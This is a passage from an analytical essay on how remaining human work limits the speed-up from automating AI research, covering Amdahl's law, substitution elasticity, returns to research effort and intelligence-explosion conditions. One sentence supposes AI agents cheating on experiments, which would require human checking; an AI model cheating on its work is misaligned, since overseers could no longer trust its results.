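The length of that wait depends on how much of the research only people can do. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours on a project choosing the question and judging the results, and another 90 writing code and running experiments. If AI does the coding and experiments a thousand times faster, they take about five and a half minutes. The choosing and judging still take 10 hours, so the whole project takes just over 10 hours instead of 100, which makes it about ten times faster.

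This is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors. As a formula:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}$$

Here $h$ is the human share, the fraction of the original time that went into work AI can't do, and $s$ is how many times faster the rest becomes. The speed-up refers to how fast research runs, which is not the same as the pace of progress. With $s$ at 1,000, research can run about 2 times faster if the human share is 50%, about 10 times faster if it is 10%, and about 91 times faster if it is 1%. Infinitely fast AI would only raise these figures to $1/h$, which is 2, 10 and 100.

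Once AI is this fast, making it faster hardly speeds up research. With a human share of 10%, another tenfold increase in AI's speed raises the research speed-up from 9.91 times to 9.99 times. Cutting the human share to 5% instead raises the speed-up to almost 20 times.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents. The agents take the place of processors, and the limit comes from the part of a task that is new enough to need a person's thinking, which extra agents don't shorten. The paper's simulations only check that its conclusions follow from its assumptions, so they aren't evidence about real laboratories. The paper also describes a way around the limit, based on Gustafson's law, another rule about computers. Someone with a thousand processors can take on a bigger job instead of finishing the same one sooner. Likewise, a researcher with a thousand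 agents could get far more routine work done in the same time.

### When extra AI work can replace human work

A company can save a little human research work by using a great deal more AI work. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it assumes that every project needs the same amount of human work, however fast the rest becomes. For example, if a researcher needs an hour to decide whether a small gain is real, the company could have AI repeat the experiment fifty times, and the researcher might then need only five minutes.

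The substitution elasticity, $\sigma$, measures how easily AI work can replace human work. At 0, no amount of AI work makes up for missing human work. Between 0 and 1, extra AI work helps, but some human work remains essential and research eventually hits a ceiling. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law allows for any share and any productivity but assumes the strongest possible bottleneck.

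Tadepalli gives a formula that works for any $\sigma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R^* = \left(\alpha^{1/\sigma} X^{-\rho} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} L^{-\rho}\right)^{-1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

$R^*$ is research capacity, the most research a company can do if it divides its people and AI among the tasks in the best way. $L$ is the number of human researchers, and $X$ is the amount of AI labour, in researcher-equivalents. $\alpha$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do, so $1-\alpha$ is the human-only share, the same as $h$ above. $\rho$ depends only on $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is positive, so $X$ and $L$ are raised to a negative power, which gives the scarcer kind of labour the larger effect on the total.

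The formula holds while $\alpha$ is at most $X/(L+X)$. Above that, there is so little AI labour per automated task that people do better to take back some of those tasks, and capacity is $L+X$. If AI labour is a thousand times human labour, this happens only when AI can do more than about 99.9% of the tasks.

Even unlimited AI labour can't raise capacity above

$$\bar{R} = L(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

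When $\sigma$ is 0, this bound is $L/h$, Amdahl's ceiling. Tadepalli's baseline $\sigma$ is 0.61, which changes the exponent on $h$ from −1 to about −2.56. Cutting the human-only share to a tenth of its size then raises the bound 367-fold instead of tenfold.

The table compares the two approaches. The Amdahl column gives the speed-up of research, and the other two give research capacity as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

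| Human-only share | Amdahl's law, AI 1,000 times as fast | σ = 0.61, AI labour 1,000 times the human stock | σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 207 | 367 |
| 1% | 91 | 959 | 134,000 |

At a human-only share of 50%, the company has almost reached its ceiling, and more AI labour would add almost nothing. At 1%, relying on people slows the company very little. It has 1,001 units of labour, counting its human staff as one unit, and gets 959 units' worth of research from them. More AI labour would still help a great deal.

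Nearly all of the difference between the Amdahl column and the one beside it comes from $\sigma$. Setting $\sigma$ to 0 in Tadepalli's formula gives 2, 10 and 100, which is close to Amdahl's law. The remaining difference arises because the steps in Amdahl's law happen one after another, so people sit idle while AI works, whereas in Tadepalli's model people and AI work at the same time.

In the 10% row, research capacity rises 207-fold. With the duplication exponent $\lambda$ again at 0.5, this makes progress about 14 times as fast at first ($207^{0.5}$). The same AI labour would make progress 32 times as fast if there were no human-only tasks, and about 3 times as fast with a fixed recipe.

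Under the same assumptions as the earlier example of a one-off jump, the first year would bring 6.2 years of progress at the old pace with no human-only tasks, 4.6 years with $\sigma$ at 0.61 and 2.0 years with a fixed recipe. Leaving a tenth of the tasks to people therefore reduces the first year's progress by a quarter if $\sigma$ is 0.61 and by two-thirds if the recipe is fixed. The 2.0-year figure may be too low, because if people finish each project ten times sooner instead of running ten at once, they should duplicate less of each other's work, and the pace could more than triple.

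### Which tasks people can't hand over

According to Anthropic, its researchers are still better than its models at picking important problems, judging whether to believe a result and recognising when to give up on an approach. Extra AI work could replace some of the human judgement in each task. Agents can rebuild a surprising result from scratch several times, which leaves less doubt about it. They can follow ten approaches at once, so nobody has to guess early which will fail. A company can also investigate many small problems instead of picking the best one.

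Large training runs are so expensive that a company can't try ten versions of its largest one and pick the best. Somebody has to judge from smaller experiments what will work at full scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence on how well this can be done. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and more research might improve the methods.

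Some human steps are strict requirements because of their purpose. If a law or a company rule requires a named person to approve a training run, no number of additional safety tests can replace that approval. Deciding what a model should be for is similar, at least as long as the company wants its own people to decide. Human code review, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck, is probably partly replaceable, since automated tests and AI reviewers catch some of the mistakes that a person would.

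A real company will have tasks of both kinds, and a single $\sigma$ averages over them, which can mislead. If 1% of the work were a strict requirement, research capacity could never exceed 100 times that of the human staff, even if AI could easily replace everything else. The table gives 959 for the same 1% because at $\sigma = 0.61$ AI work can partly make up for limited human work.

### How little anyone knows about σ

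Nobody has estimated $\sigma$ for AI research, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The 0.61 comes from GATE, a model of AI automation across the whole economy built by the research group Epoch AI. Two similar models use 0.5 and 0.67. All three draw on estimates of how easily firms in general replace labour with capital such as machinery. Those estimates don't measure how well cheap experiments can replace a researcher's judgement. Tadepalli allows for values from 0 to 0.83.

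That range covers very different outcomes. With a human-only share of 10% and AI labour still a thousand times the human stock, the formula gives the following:

| σ | Research capacity, compared with people alone | Initial pace of progress at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 27 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 93 times | 10 times |
| 0.61 | 207 times | 14 times |
| 0.83 | 533 times | 23 times |

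Whitfill and Wu (2025) provide the closest thing to direct evidence in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research computing power substitutes for researchers. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when they counted all research computing power, which means that the two replace each other easily. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and means that the two don't replace each other at all.

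So the same four companies' records support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an input. The estimates also concern computing power for experiments and training runs, whereas $\sigma$ concerns AI systems doing a researcher's thinking. Chan and colleagues likewise found no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. Any forecast that uses a particular value of $\sigma$ is therefore based on a guess, and 0.61 isn't obviously a better guess than 0.3.

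### Weak links, and moving people to them

Some economists expect the remaining human tasks to limit the speed-up a great deal. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks "weak links". A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which matrix the computer should invert, which it then does almost instantly, and what hypothesis to test. Jones expects economic growth to accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

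*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts this into a model of the US economy. Its formula for combining tasks is much like Tadepalli's, and every task is essential. If output were infinite on all tasks except one, total output would equal the output of that one. As evidence, the paper uses the share of US private business income that goes to computers, which rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. The model predicts this when $\sigma$ is below 1, because the price of computing falls faster than its usefulness grows.

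Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$ at 0.3, half of Tadepalli's baseline. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour give values from about 0.3 to 0.7, which they treat as an upper limit. The studies partly measure firms moving tasks from people to machines, while $\sigma$ applies to a fixed division of tasks. This is a good argument against taking 0.61 from economy-wide data. But it doesn't establish 0.3 for AI research, because a laboratory can redesign an experiment in an afternoon, much faster than a factory can be rebuilt.

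*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay responding to the paper, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' growth forecasts to this issue. Economists see bottlenecks as a serious constraint, while many people in AI expect large effects within decades or even years.

A common reply is that when AI takes over a task such as coding, the people who used to do it can help with whatever is left. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies this in a model where the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Workers have a fixed amount of time, which they spend on the remaining tasks once machines take over some of them. Automation therefore makes work on the remaining bottlenecks more valuable, and workers' income can rise.

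The reply is right, but the formulas above already include it. In the 100-hour project, the researcher gets ten times as much done only by spending the freed 90 hours on choosing and judging for other projects. Tadepalli's ceiling can be split into two factors in the same way:

$$\frac{\bar{R}}{L} = \frac{1}{h} \times \left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The factor $1/h$ comes from moving everyone to the human-only tasks, and the other factor comes from replacing some of that human work with AI work. With $h$ at 10% and $\sigma$ at 0.61, moving people raises the ceiling on the speed-up tenfold, and substitution raises it by a further factor of about 37. Amdahl's law already includes the benefit of moving people, so adding that benefit again counts it twice.

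The speed-up also depends on how many people can do the remaining work, and a company's headcount is a poor guide to that. Tadepalli's model treats every person as equally good at every task. Suppose instead that at a company of 1,000, 100 senior researchers have always done the 10% of work that AI can't do, and the other 900 people would be no good at it. Freeing those 900 then adds almost nothing. With a fixed recipe, research would not speed up at all, because the 100 seniors were already working on these tasks full time. With $\sigma$ at 0.61, capacity would rise about 32-fold instead of 207-fold. Retraining would help, and so would AI tools that let the seniors work faster.

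### Common errors about the human share

The share of code that AI writes can be much higher than the share of research it has automated. Chan and colleagues cite two figures for Anthropic. By May 2026, AI systems were writing over 80% of the company's approved code, but in August they completed 26% of its research and development work autonomously, with only high-level human supervision.

Amdahl's law gives a research speed-up of about 5 if humans do 20% of the work, and about 1.35 if they do 74%. The 1.35 is probably too low, because AI also speeds up much of the work that it doesn't do alone. The figure of 5 has no sound basis, because it treats writing code as the whole job. If coding used to take 40% of researchers' time and AI now does 80% of it, AI has removed 32% of the work, and research can run at most 1.47 times as fast.

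The human share also has to be a share of the time the work took before AI sped it up. After automation, the researcher in the 100-hour project still spends 10 hours on it, but the whole project takes only 10.09 hours. A time-use survey taken then would put the human share near 100%, but the correct figure for the formula is still 10%.

Estimates of the speed-up will be too high if they count the time a person spends on a decision but not the time the research spends waiting for it. Suppose only one hour of a 100-hour project needs a person, and AI does the other 99 hours' work a thousand times faster. The project would take about 1.1 hours, a speed-up of 91. If it also had to wait nine hours for the right person to be free, it would take 10.1 hours, a speed-up of 9.9. Ten hours of human work with no wait would limit the speed-up by the same amount.

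A company can offset some of this delay by giving its agents other projects while they wait. That keeps up total research, but it doesn't help a project whose next experiment depends on the answer. The position of the human steps also matters. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), AI can carry out a run of consecutive steps as a "chain", and improvements in AI then raise productivity non-linearly. Ten human decisions scattered through a project break up these chains, so they can slow it much more than the same ten made in one meeting at the start, even if they take a person equally long.

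History suggests that growth depends heavily on automating new tasks, but people also tend to assume that the human tasks will stay the same. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks in US private business had stayed as it was in 1950, productivity growth from then until 2023 would have been 87% lower, even though machines would have kept improving, mostly at tasks they already did. (The calculation depends on when each task was automated. Jones and Tonetti got these dates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call the measurement "heroic".) A calculation that keeps the human share of AI research at 10% for five years could be equally misleading, although the share might not fall fast enough to sustain an acceleration.

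The human share can also rise. When every task is essential, a new human task may slow the research rather than contribute to it. For example, a company that gives its agents more freedom might need people to check whether the agents cheated on an experiment, which nobody had to do when people ran it. If such checks raised the human share from 10% to 12%, the speed-up of research under Amdahl's law would fall from 9.9 to 8.3.

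## Whether progress can keep accelerating while some work stays human

If people always had to do 10% of AI research, the work could become much faster, but it couldn't keep accelerating. Adding AI labour would bring research capacity closer to a fixed ceiling while ideas kept getting harder to find, so growth would eventually slow. The traditional conclusion is that AI has to take over every task before acceleration can sustain itself. But the human-only share is unlikely to stay at 10%, and a share that keeps shrinking has quite different effects from a fixed one.

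### Starting from full automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised full automation for this reason. Economists call the problem the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Mozart's time. As everything else gets cheaper, the quartet makes up a growing share of the total cost. In research, the tasks that AI can't do would be like the quartet, and they would eventually limit how fast research advances.

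Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, assumes that AI can do every task in AI research, so none of the research depends on humans. It also assumes a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles the research workforce, and progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, $r$, are above 1.

To estimate $r$, Eth and Davidson compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers who produced it. For language models, they estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, halfway between an estimate of eight months for training and one of about four months for running the models. By contrast, efficiency doubled every 15 months in image recognition and, for a while, every 25 days in AI that played the video game Dota.

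Tadepalli collects the published estimates of $r$, including two from 2025 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and one from 2024 by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
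| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the language-model range lies entirely above it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. These figures all apply to a company that no longer needs people for its research, so they don't show whether the acceleration could start sustaining itself earlier.

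### A human share that never reaches zero

Tadepalli's model does allow for that, because in it AI never takes over everything. Two equations describe what happens as the level of AI technology, $A$, rises:

$$1-\alpha = A^{-\mu}, \qquad X = cZA^{\eta}$$

The left equation gives the human-only share, $1-\alpha$, and $\mu$ sets how fast it shrinks. If $\mu$ is 0.5, each hundredfold advance in technology cuts the share to a tenth of its previous size, so it approaches zero but never reaches it. The right equation gives the amount of AI labour, $X$, that a fixed amount of computing power, $Z$, supplies, where $\eta$ sets how fast $X$ grows and $c$ is a constant.

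Tadepalli uses "capability" for the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" for how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. A model that writes better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, because its predecessor could already write code.

With the number of people and chips fixed, progress accelerates without end if both of these hold:

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

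The efficiency condition, on the left, requires AI labour to grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas ($\beta$), after allowing for duplicated work ($\lambda$). The capability condition, on the right, requires the human-only share to shrink fast enough for the ceiling on research to rise faster than ideas get harder to find. This condition is easier to meet when AI work can replace human work well, because a higher $\sigma$ makes its right-hand side smaller.

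Dividing through gives two returns, each of which must exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

Efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the familiar $r$. Capability returns, $r_C$, are the number of times the ceiling on research doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The lower of the two determines whether progress keeps accelerating in the long run.

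If AI becomes ever more efficient while the human-only share of the work shrinks too slowly, growth slows, as the quartet example would suggest. The company gets millions of AI coders, but its few remaining human tasks take up nearly all the effective cost of research.

Acceleration can also fail in the opposite, less obvious case, where AI learns one new task after another but never becomes cheaper to run. Suppose the company has 1,000 people and its chips supply the work of another 10,000. As AI learns more tasks, the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them, while people can concentrate on fewer. Research capacity rises for a while, but it can't exceed the total labour available, which is equivalent to 11,000 people. After that the company has a fixed workforce facing ever harder ideas, as it would with 11,000 people and no AI.

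In this model, full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to keep accelerating. Even at a company whose AI could do everything, progress would eventually stop accelerating if efficiency returns were below 1.

### Task length as a stand-in for the human share

Tadepalli infers the human-only share of AI research from how long tasks take, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The human-only share is then the fraction of all working hours spent on the longer tasks.

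To estimate how working hours are spread across task lengths, he uses 96 tasks from METR's test suite that have measured human completion times. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the total hours, and tasks longer than eight hours for 37%. Above four hours he fits a Pareto distribution, under which each doubling of the horizon cuts the human-only share by the same fraction, about 60% in his fit.

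METR found that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Part of this increase came from bigger training runs, which would stop growing if hardware were fixed, so Tadepalli credits only 46% of it to software. Software progress at that pace would still cut the human-only share to about 31% of its previous size each year. A share of 50% would fall to 16% after one year, 5% after two and 1.5% after three.

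This gives capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the human-only share falls by a factor of about 2.5 and the ceiling on research rises about elevenfold. Efficiency returns are 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52), as in the earlier example of a one-off jump, so they only just meet the threshold.

Both conditions hold at these central values, but the intervals are wide. Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence:

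| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the literature, not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, and different ranges would change it. He says the data are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model is right. Forethought has separately estimated about a 50% chance that software feedback alone can sustain acceleration once AI research is automated. That is a judgement about a later stage, so its similarity to the 49% isn't evidence for either figure.

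Tadepalli is more confident in a different result. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so endless acceleration is probably limited more by how fast AI gets cheaper to run than by how fast people drop out of the work.

### Most of the acceleration can come early

Both conditions concern the long run, after unlimited progress. Forecasters also need to know what happens before then, and they can calculate it from Tadepalli's formulas. Suppose that the human-only share of tasks is 50% and that AI labour is a thousand times the human staff. That ratio is plausible because Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level, while such companies employ thousands. Suppose also that the numbers of people and chips stay fixed, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the company uses each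 improvement immediately.

The table shows the pace of progress, as a multiple of the starting pace, when the human-only share has fallen to each level.

| Human-only share | Central values | Efficiency returns of 0.8 | Central values, but AI labour starts at only 10 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 12 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
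| 0.01% | 16 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

With the central values, the share of tasks that only people do takes about nine months to fall from 50% to 10%, another three and a half months to reach 1%, and less than two more to reach 0.1%. The pace of progress rises twelvefold by the time the share reaches 1%. After that it barely rises, because efficiency returns are 1.07, only slightly above 1.

In this calculation, the human tasks limit how much AI labour can add to the pace of progress. When humans do 50% of the tasks, a thousand units of AI labour per person add little more than the first few dozen would. Each cut in the human share lets more of that labour contribute. With only ten units per person, little labour is going unused, and the pace still hasn't doubled when the human share reaches 0.01%.

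In the column for efficiency returns of 0.8, the efficiency condition fails, so by Tadepalli's definition no software intelligence explosion takes place. Progress still becomes almost nine times as fast before it begins a slow decline. A weak capability loop slows progress far more early on. With capability returns of 0.6, the bottom of Tadepalli's interval, the pace starts falling immediately and is 12% lower by the time efficiency has doubled. Low efficiency returns may well keep an acceleration from lasting for ever, but whether one starts depends more on how quickly AI takes over human tasks.

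### How well the estimates hold up

The verdict on efficiency could easily go the other way. Tadepalli's central figure combines four measurements of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen:

| Measurement | Weight | Growth in efficiency, log points a year | r if this were the only evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training of language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
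| Training for image recognition | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

He gives the running cost half the weight because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run, which is a sensible reason. But equal weights would have lowered efficiency returns to 0.92. Keeping his weights but counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort would have lowered them to 0.80. Either change would make the condition fail.

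The last row differs so much from the others because it leaves out improvements that help mainly very large models. Those made up most of the progress between 2012 and 2023, and a company with fixed hardware might not be able to repeat them. At the other extreme, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year, which would raise efficiency returns to about 2.7. None of Tadepalli's simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

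Capability returns have more room for error, but the estimate is also uncertain because its tail is fitted to only the 15 of 96 tasks that took longer than four hours. Starting the fit at two hours instead of four would lower capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.9, and starting at one hour would lower them to about 1.4. They would drop below 1 only if each doubling of the horizon removed less than about 23% of the remaining human work.

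Replacing the guess for $\sigma$ has a similar effect. If AI work couldn't make up for missing human work at all, capability returns would still be 1.35, which is enough for progress to keep accelerating. Adding the one-hour cutoff lowers them to 0.53, which is too low.

The longest task anyone timed for this sample took 18.5 hours, but research projects can run for months. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. The writer Ramez Naam points to a large gap between such tests and real work. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the comparable length was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was similar to the other months.

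Tadepalli's result depends on how fast the horizon grows, so a flat horizon would count against it, though a short one doesn't by itself. If his other values are kept, the result requires the horizon on real research tasks to double at least every 15 months or so. OpenAI's figures may understate some growth if researchers gave the models harder work as they improved, but they still give little support for extrapolating from the test suite.

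Length may also be the wrong way to sort tasks. A manager can approve a training run in five minutes, and AI's horizon has long exceeded that. If some work stays human for reasons unrelated to its length, the human-only share has a floor, and any floor above zero eventually breaks the capability condition. How soon the floor matters depends on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.61, an acceleration could go a very long way before a floor of 1% stopped it, but it would stop much earlier if that 1% were a strict requirement.

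The equations also assume that every elasticity stays constant as technology advances. That is doubtful for $\lambda$. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that nobody can divide research into useful parallel tasks without limit. If $\lambda$ fell from 0.5 to 0.46 and nothing else changed, efficiency returns would fall below 1.

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person. In the model, such an AI would count only as a more efficient researcher, although it might find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would.

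His conclusion that endless acceleration would also be a mathematical singularity depends on the shape of the equations too. Ord gives a counterexample:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\ln A$$

Starting from 10, this curve passes 500 after one unit of time and 24 million after two. Its growth rate rises forever, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. Models built from powers of $A$, like Tadepalli's, don't allow such a curve, because any sustained acceleration in them reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that a real process could do that only if the time for each pass through the feedback loop shrank towards zero.

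### Help from outside software

Tadepalli holds hardware fixed, so his acceleration has to come entirely from software. With more ways for progress to feed back into research, the requirement on each gets weaker. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the different loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fizzle out by itself. If AI also earned money that paid for more chips and data, and this loop contributed another 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and the acceleration could sustain itself. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

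Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model loops of this kind, in which advances in one research sector help the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all of software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

People would still do 95% of the tasks in the other sectors, so most kinds of research would remain largely human in this singularity. But the simulation has already replaced people in software research, so the result is less informative than it first looks about how much human work AI research itself can tolerate.

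The low figure also depends on an assumption about substitution. In their World Commerce Review column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four economists put the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13% of tasks automated and explain that bottlenecks would raise it. Their simple model sets $\sigma$ at 1, the lowest value at which human tasks impose no ceiling. With a lower value, a growing stock of AI workers would add less and less, and the growth would trail off.

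Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is close to Tadepalli's capability condition, and it means the speed of automation matters more than the share of tasks automated at any given time. The two papers aren't independent evidence, since both use the same family of task-based models. They agree on what would be sufficient, but neither documents a case of it happening.

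### How strong the loop is now

The published estimates of $r$ describe what would happen after full automation. Some people therefore object to inferring that a takeoff has begun from a published $r$ of 1.6 and a guess that AI already doubles the speed of research at the leading laboratory.

The objection is sound for a company that can't reduce its human-only share. If that share is stuck at 50% and AI labour is a thousand times that of the staff, doubling the AI labour raises research capacity by less than 1%, whatever the value of $r$. But when the share is shrinking quickly, the feedback can be stronger than you would expect from $r$ alone, as it is early in the acceleration shown in the earlier table. So before full automation, using $r$ could overestimate or underestimate the feedback.

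Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the loop as it is, with people still in it. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

They set $r$ at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much AI capability responds to efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and find that $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The remaining number, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much one more point raises research effort.

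For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which would then roughly double research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling on schedule. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

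They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI clearly benefited engineers. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point. On these numbers, the feedback loop is a bit more than half as strong as it needs to be for progress to keep accelerating.

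Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from staff describing their own productivity, and human labour is only one input to research. A lower figure would leave the loop further from the threshold.

Two other considerations make it look closer. First, the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If AI had made staff 1.3 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all sixteen, the last six would have added about 21% each, well above the threshold. Second, the threshold depends on $r$. Replacing 1 with Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models lowers the threshold to about 8.5% a point, slightly below the reported 9%.

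So the calculation doesn't establish that the feedback is too weak today. In a note for METR, two of its authors call it very loose and a first draft. Chan and colleagues think the evidence shows that the gains haven't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. That seems reasonable as long as the approach is treated as probable, not established.

Naam thinks the gap is much larger. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the formula above, that would mean research effort grows by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points, instead of by a factor of four.

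Some of Naam's evidence is in that region. Token use per OpenAI researcher rose 124-fold (tokens are the units of text that models read and write), and the company's engineers each shipped about seven times as much code. Yet researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each as on average in 2025. Naam adds that 1.6 times the experiments needn't mean 1.6 times the progress. Progress could also have risen by more than that if AI helped people choose better experiments. The comparison has no control group.

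Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway acceleration without a major conceptual breakthrough. In his view, then, progress would still face diminishing returns even without human involvement.

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end because AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in training, and AI reduces what one of them needs by a factor of a hundred. The total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half, and improving that process further saves almost nothing. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already uses half their capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

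For months, spurts like these could look like the start of a lasting acceleration. A laboratory could narrow the uncertainty most directly by running an experiment in which some teams use the newest model and others use its predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues list such a trial among the data they would like to have. It would show how much research one extra point of capability adds while people still do part of the work.

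## Limits that remain when people are removed

If each experiment at a laboratory takes forty days to run and a senior researcher then spends a day choosing the next one, replacing the researcher with an instant AI would save one day in forty-one. From outside, though, this laboratory would look much like one slowed mainly by its people, since both would have very capable AI and disappointing progress.

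Removing the last people from AI research could speed up progress, but probably by less than a forecaster would expect if they blamed people for the whole delay. Chan and colleagues list the frictions that could hold back an intelligence explosion: ideas getting harder to find, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. Full automation would remove only the friction from hard-to-automate tasks. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 conversations and data in five.

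### Computing power for experiments

An idea for training models better isn't worth much until somebody tests it, and tests use chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers have to share the computing power that a thousand people used to share. They might make up for this by choosing better experiments or learning more from each one, but if they can't, most of them will have nothing useful to do.

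Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether computing power can stand in for staff. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how companies changed their mix of the two as prices changed. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and each 1% fall in its relative price went with about 2.6% more research computing per employee. That response is large enough that computing seems able to stand in for people.

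But researchers don't need chips as such. They need to know whether an idea works in a model near the size of the largest ones, and those models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version therefore counts experiments:

$$E = x \cdot \frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

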